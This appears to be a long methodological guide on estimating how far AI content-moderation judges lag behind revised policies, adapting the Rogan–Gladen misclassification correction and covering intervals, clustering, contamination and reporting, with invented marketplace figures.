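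On a loosened case, such as the four-year-old car seat, the wrong verdict is a ban. A judge that applies the new rule bans the seat with probability *a*, and one that applies the old rule bans it with probability 1 − b. On a tightened case, such as the uncertified battery, the wrong verdict is to allow the item, and the two rates swap places:

loosened: s = (w − a) / (1 − a − b)

tightened: s = (w − b) / (1 − a − b)

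| | Loosened cases | Tightened cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 38 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Ordinary rate of the same mistake | 12% | 4% |
| Calculation | (0.38 − 0.12) / 0.84 | (0.30 − 0.04) / 0.84 |
| Staleness share | 31% | 31% |

The judge's general tendency to ban things accounts for the whole 8-point difference in raw error rates between car seats and batteries, so the higher rate for car seats doesn't mean that the judge is further behind on them. An evaluator who used the average ordinary error rate of 8% for both groups would get estimates of 36% for car seats and 26% for batteries, and might look for a nonexistent cause of the difference.

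With equal numbers of loosened and tightened cases, the average rate gives the right overall answer, (0.34 − 0.08) / 0.84 = 31%. The equal numbers also cancel a small extra tendency for the judge to ban in the changed cases, such as one caused by a "revised" label.

A staleness share of 31% means the judge applied the old rule to about 62 of the 200 changed cases. Ordinary errors made about 5 of those verdicts correct, so the old rule caused about 57 wrong verdicts. The other 11 of the 68 wrong verdicts were ordinary errors. The formula can't identify which wrong verdicts belong to which group.

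### The same correction in medical screening

Epidemiologists have used this calculation for decades. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how many have a disease, and gave the adjustment now known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

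Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. The staleness formula is the same equation with different labels.

| Medical screening | Loosened cases in the marketplace | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The person has the disease | The judge applies the old rule | Unknown |
| The test is positive | The verdict matches the old rule | 38% |
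| Sensitivity | Chance of the old verdict when the judge applies the old rule | 96% |
| Specificity | Chance of the new verdict when the judge applies the new rule | 88% |
| Prevalence | Staleness share | 31% |

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9% lowers the estimate to 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could well be zero. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity on only 32 uninfected people. An estimate of lag could be imprecise for the same reason if the judge is tested on hundreds of changed cases but only a few dozen unchanged ones.

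The correction can also produce an impossible value. If the marketplace's judge erred on 5% of changed cases and 8% of unchanged ones, its staleness share would be −4%. A small negative share is probably due to chance. A large one means that the ordinary error rate doesn't apply to the changed cases. Edwards and colleagues would describe such error rates as incompatible with the observed data.

### Recent work on correcting AI judges

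Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. They simulated a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Its raw scores overstated a model's accuracy whenever the true accuracy was below 75%. With 1,000 test answers and 200 that people had also labelled, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected intervals hardly ever did.

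They also show that the labelled sample can contain a different mix of correct and incorrect answers from the test set, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. When measuring lag, the evaluator can therefore estimate the error rates from unchanged cases, even if they were picked quite differently from the changed ones. But this still relies on the equal-error assumption in another form.

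The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 0.84 for the marketplace's judge and zero for a judge that guesses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction's statistical properties assuming *J* is not zero, but in practice a small *J* is nearly as bad because dividing by it magnifies every error in the inputs. *Who Drifted* (2026) found a similar limit when it calibrated a cheap judge's scores against those of a stronger one. Calibration removed the cheap judge's upward bias on every criterion, but its verbosity scores carried almost no information.

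Some newer methods give tighter estimates than Rogan–Gladen. Prediction-powered inference, for example, combines a small sample in which the true answer is known with the judge's verdicts on a larger sample. Here the true answer would be which rule the judge applied, and no human labeller can see that. The judge's stated reasons are the nearest substitute, but the judge sometimes makes them up after the verdict. The evaluator therefore has to use Rogan–Gladen and accept its assumption about error rates.

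### The confidence interval

Suppose the evaluator tests *n* changed and *m* unchanged cases, with equal numbers in each direction. If all the cases are independent, the variance of the staleness share is approximately

[w(1 − w)/n + (1 − 2s)² × e(1 − e)/m] / (1 − 2e)²

With 200 changed and 200 unchanged cases, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 23% to 39%. The separate estimates for each direction are much less certain, with intervals of about 18–43% for the loosened cases and 20–43% for the tightened ones. Both estimates are exactly 31% because this example is invented. In real data, an exact match would be partly luck.

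The simple normal interval is fine for these numbers, but it gets worse with small samples or very low error rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval is known to perform poorly. The two separate intervals above use the version recommended by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before calculating.

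*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the normal interval is unreliable for small samples. In its simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with smaller samples. If a judge makes no errors on 20 unchanged cases, the normal interval for its ordinary error rate has zero width, as if those cases proved that the judge never errs. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0 to 16%.

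A marketplace that only wants to know whether a judge is good enough could use a test instead of an interval. *Noisy but Valid* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold when an imperfect judge counts the failures. Its pass mark is stricter to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. An evaluator could adapt it to certify that the staleness share is below, say, 10%.

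### Two hundred cases from two rule changes

The interval of 23–39% is calculated as if the 200 changed cases were independent, but 100 of them test the car seat rule and the other 100 test the battery rule. If the judge's training data included a news story about the car seat rule, that would affect its verdicts on all 100 car seat cases. Adding more of these cases would measure more precisely how the judge handles car seats, but wouldn't show how it will handle the next revision.

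*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval, and NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, points out that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. For a lagging judge, an estimate could apply to these 200 listings, to other listings under the same two rules, or to other revisions. The interval of 23–39% applies to other listings under the same two rules, though most readers will assume it applies to other revisions.

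The usual remedy for related cases is a clustered standard error, which adds up how far the cases in each group deviate together from the overall mean. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for model evaluations and gives the formula

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)

where *x* is the score on a case, x̄ is the mean, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different cases from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library that does the calculation.

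However, the formula is unreliable with only two groups. For the marketplace's overall error rate of 34%, it gives a standard error of 2.8 points, which can't be right because it is smaller than the 3.3 points for independent cases. The two groups' error rates, 38% and 30%, happen to be close, and two rates are far too few to estimate how much revisions vary.

Economists have studied this problem because new laws often affect only one or two regions. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) ran simulations that compared a few treated units with 100 untreated ones when the treatment had no effect. A test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 35% of the time with two treated units and 15% with five. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the normal approximation can be poor with few groups, even if each group is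 large. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) adds that having very few control groups is just as harmful. The unchanged cases should therefore also come from many parts of the policy.

Suppose two revisions gave staleness shares of 20% and 42%. The average is 31%, but a standard interval based on those two values extends 140 percentage points in each direction, so it includes every possible share from 0% to 100%. Ten revisions with the same average and spread would give 31% plus or minus 11 points.

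Spreading the same number of cases over more rule changes makes the estimate more precise. If *k* is the number of cases per rule change and *r* is the correlation between errors within a rule change, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)r. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 200 cases give about as much precision as 18 independent cases if they come from two rule changes, and about as much as 105 if they come from 20.

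*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to combine clustering with the Rogan–Gladen correction. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 labelled pairs. To get an interval, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, redrew the two error rates, and recalculated the corrected figure, repeating this 10,000 times. An evaluator with 20 or more revisions could draw revisions instead of papers. With two revisions, half of the draws would contain the same revision twice. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group when samples are small, but that can't make up for having so few revisions either. An evaluator with only two or three should report each one separately and make no claim about revisions in general.

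### Removing contested cases

The calculation so far treats all 200 changed cases as having one correct verdict. Suppose the expert panel had classed 40 of them as contested, and that these 40 contain 22 of the 68 supposed errors. The other 160 cases contain 46 errors, an error rate of 28.75%, so

s = (0.2875 − 0.08) / 0.84 = 25%

with an interval of about 16–33% if the cases are independent. This assumes that the settled cases are still half loosened and half tightened. If all 40 contested cases had been loosened ones, the estimate would be 26%, and if all had been tightened ones, 24%. The balance therefore matters little here, although it would matter more for a judge with a stronger lean.

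Applying the formula to the contested cases alone would give a staleness share of 56%. That figure is meaningless, because a judge can reach the old verdict on those cases through a reasonable reading of the new rule.

| Figure | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on changed cases | 34% | How often the judge departs from the answer key, for any reason |
| Ordinary error rate | 8% | How often it would probably do so without a revision |
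| Staleness share, all changed cases | 31% | How often it seems to apply the old rule if every disputed case counts against it |
| Staleness share, settled cases | 25% | How often it seems to apply the old rule where experts agree on the new one |

The last figure is the best estimate of lag, but it covers only the settled cases. The judge may apply the old rule more often in contested cases, where the new text gives it less guidance. We can't tell from the verdicts whether it does.

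### If ordinary error differs on changed cases

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly borrowed error rates can mislead. Two judges marked answers to exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both fairly old and small models. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected estimate put Gemma about 13 points behind. Correcting it with one set of error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. Mistral's *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so its error rates differed between the models and both *J* values were too low to divide by reliably.

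A judge with a *J* of 0.84 is much safer. If its ordinary error rate is *d* higher on changed cases than on unchanged ones, the formula overstates the staleness share by

d(1 − 2s) / (1 − 2e)

The table shows what the 68 errors on the 200 changed cases would imply under different ordinary error rates.

| True ordinary error rate on changed cases | Staleness share |
|---|---|
| 4% | 33% |
| 8% | 31% |
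| 12% | 29% |
| 16% | 26% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 34% | 0% |

If the judge made ordinary errors twice as often on changed cases as on unchanged ones, the estimate would fall only from 31% to 26%. Ordinary errors would have to be more than four times as common on changed cases to account for the full 31%. Small estimates are much more sensitive to such differences. For example, a fully up-to-date judge with 5 extra percentage points of ordinary error on changed cases would appear to apply the old rule 6% of the time.

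### Three ways to check the assumption

The evaluator can choose unchanged cases that resemble the changed ones in subject, length and difficulty, but the correct verdict under the new policy must also match. A nine-year-old car seat is a poor match for a four-year-old one because both versions ban it, so it shows how often the judge wrongly allows a seat. For the loosened cases, the evaluator needs to know how often the judge wrongly bans something allowed. Certified batteries are a poor match for uncertified ones for the same reason. Better matches would be used pushchairs that both versions allow and recalled batteries that both versions ban.

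Matching can still fail if the judge is unusually cautious about car seats but not about pushchairs. Its ordinary error would then be higher on the changed cases only, and the formula would count the difference as lag. The judge could also misread the seat's age, which the new rule requires it to read, while a pushchair listing may have no such detail.

The evaluator can run the same cases with the old policy in the prompt and the listings dated before the revision, then count how often the judge departs from the old verdict. Reusing the cases keeps differences in subject from affecting the result. The count gives a direct estimate of how reliably the judge applies the old rule when instructed to, which is the sensitivity in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

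It doesn't give the specificity, because that depends on how reliably the judge applies the new rule. Under the old ban, a judge only needs to notice that the listing is for a used car seat. Under the new rule, it also has to check the seat's age against the six-year limit, so it might make many errors there even if it made almost none under the ban. If the evaluator used the low error rate from the old version for both, the staleness share would come out too high.

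The evaluator can run the same cases on a judge whose training data ended well after the revision. Suppose this newer judge gets 14% of changed cases and 6% of unchanged ones wrong. If it has fully learned the new rule, the 8-point gap must come from the changed cases being harder. Adding those 8 points to the older judge's ordinary error rate gives 16%, so the older judge's staleness share is (0.34 − 0.16) / 0.68 = 26%.

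Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. It assumes that the extra difficulty of changed cases is the same for both judges, which could mean that it adds the same amount to each judge's error rate or multiplies each rate by the same factor. If it multiplies the rates, the older judge's rate rises from 8% to about 19%, and its staleness share falls to 24%. Subtracting the newer judge's apparent staleness share of 9% from the older judge's 31% gives 22%, which is too low because extra difficulty adds fewer wrong verdicts when a judge is already applying the old rule to many cases.

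The comparison can make the older judge look more or less outdated than it is. If the newer judge is also partly outdated despite its later cutoff, some of its verdicts based on the old rule will be counted as errors caused by difficulty, and the older judge will look too current. If the newer judge is more capable, the changed cases may be easy for it but hard for the older judge, which will then look too outdated. Using a newer model from the same developer with the same prompt removes some of these differences. Several newer judges are better than one, for the same reason that several revisions are.

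The three checks have different weaknesses, so agreement among them is reassuring. If they give 24%, 26% and 31%, the evaluator can report that range with some confidence, although agreement does not prove it is right. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' quality did not differ significantly between them. Yet with Mistral as the judge, an estimate based on shared error rates put Gemma 9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero.

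### How many cases to test

For a 95% interval of plus or minus *d*, with equal numbers of changed and unchanged cases, the number needed of each is

n = 1.96² × [w(1 − w) + (1 − 2s)² × e(1 − e)] / [(1 − 2e)² × d²]

The evaluator must guess *w*, *e* and *s* in advance, perhaps from a pilot test. With the marketplace's figures, *n* is about 1.28 / *d*². The last two columns assume ten cases per rule change and a correlation of 0.1 within each, for both changed and unchanged cases.

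| Interval | Changed cases, if independent | Changed cases, if clustered | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 128 | 243 | 25 |
| ±8 points | 200 | 380 | 38 |
| ±5 points | 512 | 973 | 98 |

Few platforms revise 98 rules between one judge's training cutoff and the next judge's release. An evaluator will usually run out of revisions to test long before running out of money for test cases, so for most policies, an estimate about revisions in general probably can't be precise to within 5 points.

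Detecting that a judge is outdated takes fewer cases than measuring how outdated it is. With an ordinary error rate of 8%, about 176 independent cases of each kind would be enough to detect a staleness share of 10% four times out of five, at the 5% significance level. Detecting a share of 5% would take about 680 of each kind.

An equal split between changed and unchanged cases is a sensible default because the evaluator doesn't know beforehand whether the judge is up to date. At a staleness share of 31%, the changed cases account for about 95% of the variance, and using four or five of them for every unchanged case would be more efficient. But if the judge is up to date, both kinds contribute equally to the variance.

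Running each case several times helps with jitter, up to a point. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from easy to hard, a second run cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The evaluator should average the runs for each case before calculating the standard error. Counting five runs of 200 cases as 1,000 cases would make the interval far too narrow.

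Using another AI model to label thousands of extra cases may also add little precision. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested whether combining a judge's predictions with a small sample of workers' ratings would make estimates more precise, and found almost no gain. The predictions explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the ratings, which limits the possible reduction in standard error to about 4%. A model that predicts the experts' verdicts more accurately would help more. If the policy was revised recently, however, the labelling model may be outdated in the same way as the judge, and the extra labels would then hide the lag.

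## Expressing the lag in versions and months, and repeating the test

A staleness share measures how often a judge applies an old rule, but not how old that rule is. If a policy has several past versions, the evaluator can score the same verdicts against each one to see which version they match best.

### Matching verdicts to past versions

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) measured how many years question-answering models lag behind. They collected 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and compared the models' answers with the correct ones for every year. Llama 2's answers best matched those for 2019, although its training data ran to September 2022. The model is now very old, but the method works for judges if each revision has its own separating cases, on which the policy versions before and after it require opposite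 verdicts, since a two-way verdict only splits the versions into two groups.

Suppose the marketplace also has a policy on home-made food, with four versions so far. Each revision allowed one product and banned another, and the evaluator has 25 cases for each product. The judge sees no policy text, and its ordinary error rate is 6% in both directions.

| Version took effect | Newly allowed | Newly banned | Judge follows the newer rule | Staleness share | 95% interval |
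|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | – | – | – | – | – |
| September 2024 | Jam | Canned meat | 47 of 50 | 0% | 0–12% |
| May 2025 | Cream cakes | Raw-milk cheese | 41 of 50 | 14% | 4–28% |
| February 2026 | Frozen meals | Fermented drinks | 12 of 50 | 80% | 64–91% |

For February 2026, the judge got 38 of 50 cases wrong, so its staleness share is (0.76 − 0.06) / 0.88 = 80%. The intervals treat the 6% as exact and apply only to other listings under the same revision.

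Each rule changed only once, so the evaluator can compare all 150 verdicts with every version.

| Version | Matches, September 2024 cases | Matches, May 2025 cases | Matches, February 2026 cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 3 | 9 | 38 | 50 |
| September 2024 | 47 | 9 | 38 | 94 |
| May 2025 | 47 | 41 | 38 | 126 |
| February 2026 | 47 | 41 | 12 | 100 |

The May 2025 version fits best. A judge that always applied it would match about 141 verdicts, so this judge must sometimes use another version. If the three groups of cases are comparable, subtracting neighbouring staleness shares suggests that the judge applies the September 2024 version about 14% of the time, the May 2025 version 66% and the current version 20%.

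A gradual rise in the shares may be normal. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between editions of medical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15%, and one of two other wrong answers 3%. The tested models were steadily less accurate on more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at their training cutoffs. If judges behave the same way, the best-fitting version is only a rough summary, and the evaluator should publish the share for every revision. When a recent revision has a lower share than an earlier one, no single version describes the judge well.

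### Two measures of time

The marketplace replaced the May 2025 version in February 2026. In December 2026 the judge's lag is therefore one version, or ten months, while the version it applies is 19 months old.

The lag is how long the judge's rule has been out of force. If the marketplace began using the judge in June 2026, it has about six months of decisions to review, rather than the full ten months of the lag. The age of the version roughly indicates how old the judge's knowledge is, which helps when looking for the cause in its training data. A high age is not a fault in itself, because if the marketplace had made no revision since May 2025, a fully up-to-date judge would also apply a 19-month-old version, and its lag would be zero.

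Software engineers use similar measures of how outdated a program's components are. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (2026) lists measures including the number of missed versions and the time between release dates. Measuring the time between release dates would put the judge nine months behind, from May 2025 to February 2026. That figure would stay the same until the next revision, however long the judge went uncorrected, so this measure suits policies less well. *MALTA* (2026) cites research in which several measures together captured more than any one alone. The same is probably true for judges, since missing one version matters less when a policy changes every month than when it changes every three years.

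### When one number misleads

The 80% for February 2026 combines two rules. If the judge allows 11 of the 25 frozen meals but bans only 1 of the 25 fermented drinks, its staleness share is 57% for frozen meals and about 100% for fermented drinks. With so few cases, the interval for frozen meals runs from 35% to 77%. Even this rough result is more useful than the average, because the marketplace could send fermented drinks to human reviewers until it has fixed the judge.

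When a policy restores an old rule, a judge can give correct verdicts without being up to date. Suppose the marketplace banned home-made sausages in January 2024, allowed them that September and banned them again in February 2026. A judge that rejects sausages may be applying the 2026 ban or still applying the 2024 one, and its verdicts on new listings will be correct either way until the rule changes again. Cases about other products can help show which ban it is applying. The evaluator can also give the judge a sausage listing from 2025. Allowing it would suggest that the judge's standards reflect the September 2024 change, but rejecting it would prove little, because some judges apply the newest rule to every listing, whatever its date.

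Matching gives a result even for a judge that follows none of the versions. A judge that bans all home-made food would match each version on 75 of the 150 verdicts, and the formula would give a staleness share of 50% for every revision. A poor best fit therefore suggests that the judge has some other standard.

In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) found several such standards in 28 models that answered questions about Australian clinical rules. On a few questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, the wrong answers gave an older rule, the rule for the general population or another country's rule. Supplying the rule corrected 684 of 791 failures across the benchmark, but Epstein points out that this does not show whether a model held an older rule or none at all.

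### Why each clause needs its own result

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tests three moderation criteria separately: whether a text contains offensive language, whether its author has harmful intent, and whether it gives usable instructions for causing harm. Existing datasets mix these into one label, so the researchers created DECO (Diagnostic Evaluation of Content). GPT-4.1 scores each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording and procedural detail, without seeing the criteria. Fixed thresholds then turn the scores into a label for each criterion.

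The table gives accuracy on ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot. The last column shows how often the model got both verdicts right on texts that violate only one of the two criteria, intent and instructions.

| Model | Mixed label | Offensive language | Harmful intent | Usable instructions | Both right when intent and instructions differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 7% |
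| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 90% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 64% | 68% | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 86% | 62% | 63% | 15% |

In one example, someone asks how to kill a person and get away with it. The question shows harmful intent but contains no instructions. Llama still classified it as unsafe on both criteria.

The DECO labels are approximate. When five people labelled 200 texts from the study's four datasets, their majority verdict matched DECO's labels on 82% of texts for offensive language, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. That sample deliberately included many texts where intent and instructions differ, so wrong labels probably don't explain scores as low as 6–17%. These results show that a judge can score over 90% on a mixed label and fail badly on one part of the policy. They don't measure lag, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the three criteria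 coexist.

### What platforms and laboratories publish

Pinterest already collects most of what it would need to measure lag. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's experts relabel a fixed set of content whenever a policy changes. Comparing the old and new labels shows which items are changed cases. But Pinterest scores its human and AI labellers against the new labels as a whole, which can hide lag. Tian and colleagues consider the overall score sufficient because it would fall if a labeller got worse on rules still in force. Scoring changed and unchanged cases separately would require no new labels.

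Pinterest also uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to violating content each day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes typical volumes of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per policy area, enough to detect weekly changes of 5–6.5% relative to the average. Pinterest stores the prompt, policy and model versions for every run, and periodically relabels older content to keep figures comparable. Such data could reveal a lagging judge. If the marketplace bans a common product and the measured share of violations doesn't rise, the judge may still be applying the old rule.

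OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec with 596 prompts on 225 clauses, and a GPT-5 model grades the answers. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report 72% compliance for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They expect some of this increase to come from changes to the Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. Scoring changed and unchanged clauses separately would show how much, but with fewer than three prompts per clause on average, scores for single clauses would be very imprecise.

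Outsiders can monitor judges too. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) query OpenAI and DeepSeek models and OpenAI's moderation classifier on 421 topics every two weeks. In August 2025 they detected a large, unannounced rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of content related to Israel. Without access to internal policies, they couldn't tell whether the rule or the model had changed.

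None of these publications gives a staleness share. In September 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) still described the effect of policy changes on AI moderation verdicts as an open question.

### When to repeat the test

The marketplace should run the full test after every revision and whenever it changes the judge, the prompt or the surrounding software. After a revision, the evaluator also has to re-sort the existing cases. If the next version lowers the car seat limit to three years, the four-year-old seat becomes prohibited again and no longer distinguishes the newest version from the original ban.

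Between revisions, a short monthly run can detect unannounced changes to the judge. *Who Drifted* proposes using a fixed set of anchor cases with human labels, because only a change in the judge can alter its scores on them. If the policy also changes, the anchors should be cases whose correct verdict is the same under every version, such as the nine-year-old car seat.

Replacing a judge can change the ordinary errors as well as the lag. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three models that scored research proposals. Unlike its predecessor, Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls on anchor cases before any switch. A newer version isn't always better. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), agreement on essay scores rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 and fell when Sonnet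 4.6 replaced 4.5.

Fixing the model version prevents such surprises but doesn't remove jitter. When *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran fixed versions of Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on the same comparisons, 5.16% of one version's verdicts changed and 14.71% of the other's. The evaluator therefore needs a new jitter estimate for each version.

Every revision also provides material for new cases. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) compared medical guidance from December 2025 with the September 2026 edition. Gemini extracted the substantive differences and turned them into 630 patient scenarios on 140 topics. This method is fast, but the scenarios test answers only against the new guidance, so an evaluator using it to measure lag would also have to record the verdict under the old guidance.

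Answer keys also go out of date. Epstein stored a source, a quotation and an effective date for each question, and software checked that each quotation was still on its page. Even so, one answer was out of date. A quotation can stay on its page after a newer edition appears elsewhere, so somebody also has to look for new editions.

### Private cases and judges that have seen the test

Published test cases can enter the training data of later judges. The evaluator should therefore publish a few examples and keep the rest private, as Epstein did with 112 of 142 questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends publishing the procedure for generating cases instead of the cases. Running private cases on a hosted judge still sends them to its provider, so it helps to save some for later tests.

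Suppose a new judge gets 48 of 50 published car seat and battery cases right. If it also gets 47 of 50 private cases right, it has very likely learned the rule. If it gets only 15 right, it has probably memorised the published ones. This comparison assumes that both sets are equally difficult, which can be checked by testing a judge trained before the cases were public. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that such comparisons depend on a suitable reference and don't establish the cause.

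The evaluator can also change one decisive fact in a published case, for example by raising the seat's age from four years to nine. A judge that still allows the seat may be repeating the published verdict. Testing the judge on new listings of nine-year-old seats would show whether it is misreading ages instead.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) advises benchmark designers to check whether models have already seen the source material. In a test of lag, that material is the policy, and a judge that learned the new rule from it is up to date. But a judge may also have learned the rule from explanations published with the test. It would then do well on private cases too, but its score would be a poor guide to how it handles revisions that nobody had written a test about.

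### A one-page report

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan recommends that developers report results for each behaviour and sub-behaviour in their specifications, including after release, and say how often they test. The template below applies this to lag, using the home-made food example and further invented figures.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model and dated version, reasoning setting, in use since June 2026 |
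| Training | Stated cutoff August 2025, released December 2025 |
| Policy | Current version from February 2026, plus three earlier versions |
| Test | 4 December 2026, no policy text in the prompt, majority verdict of five runs |
| Changed cases | 50 per revision, half loosened and half tightened, 100 of the 150 private |
| Unchanged cases | 400, half allowed and half banned |
| Answer key | Five experts labelled each version separately and removed 14 contested cases |
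| Ordinary error | 6% on allowed items, 6% on banned items |
| Jitter and effect of rewording | 2%, plus 1 percentage point |
| Staleness share by revision | 0% (0–12%), 14% (4–28%), 80% (64–91%) |
| Latest revision by clause | Frozen meals 57% (35–77%), fermented drinks 100% (85–100%) |
| Best-fitting version | May 2025, matching 126 of 150 verdicts |
| Lag | One version, ten months |
| Age of the version applied | 19 months |
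| Latest revision with the new text in the prompt | Staleness share of 9% |
| Previous test of the same judge | September 2026: staleness share of 78% for the latest revision, lag of seven months |

The last row shows why the test date matters. The judge hardly changed between September and December, but its lag grew by three months.

### Faults to look for in someone else's report

- A single accuracy figure covers changed and unchanged cases.
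- The authors count every wrong verdict on a changed case as stale, or give no ordinary error rate.
- All the changed cases come from rules that became looser, or all from rules that became stricter.
- Hundreds of cases test only one or two revisions, but the authors draw conclusions about revisions in general.
- The report doesn't say whether the judge had the new policy in its prompt.
- The authors rely on a stated training cutoff without considering the effective one.
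- "Months behind" could mean the time since the old version's replacement, the age of that version or the gap between two release dates.
- The authors name a best-fitting version but not how many verdicts it matches.
- Old and new judges face only the newest policy, and the authors attribute the whole difference to the quality of the judges.
- The answer key has no effective dates, or the authors don't say how many contested cases they removed.
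- A combined figure such as the Policy Invariance Score appears without its components.
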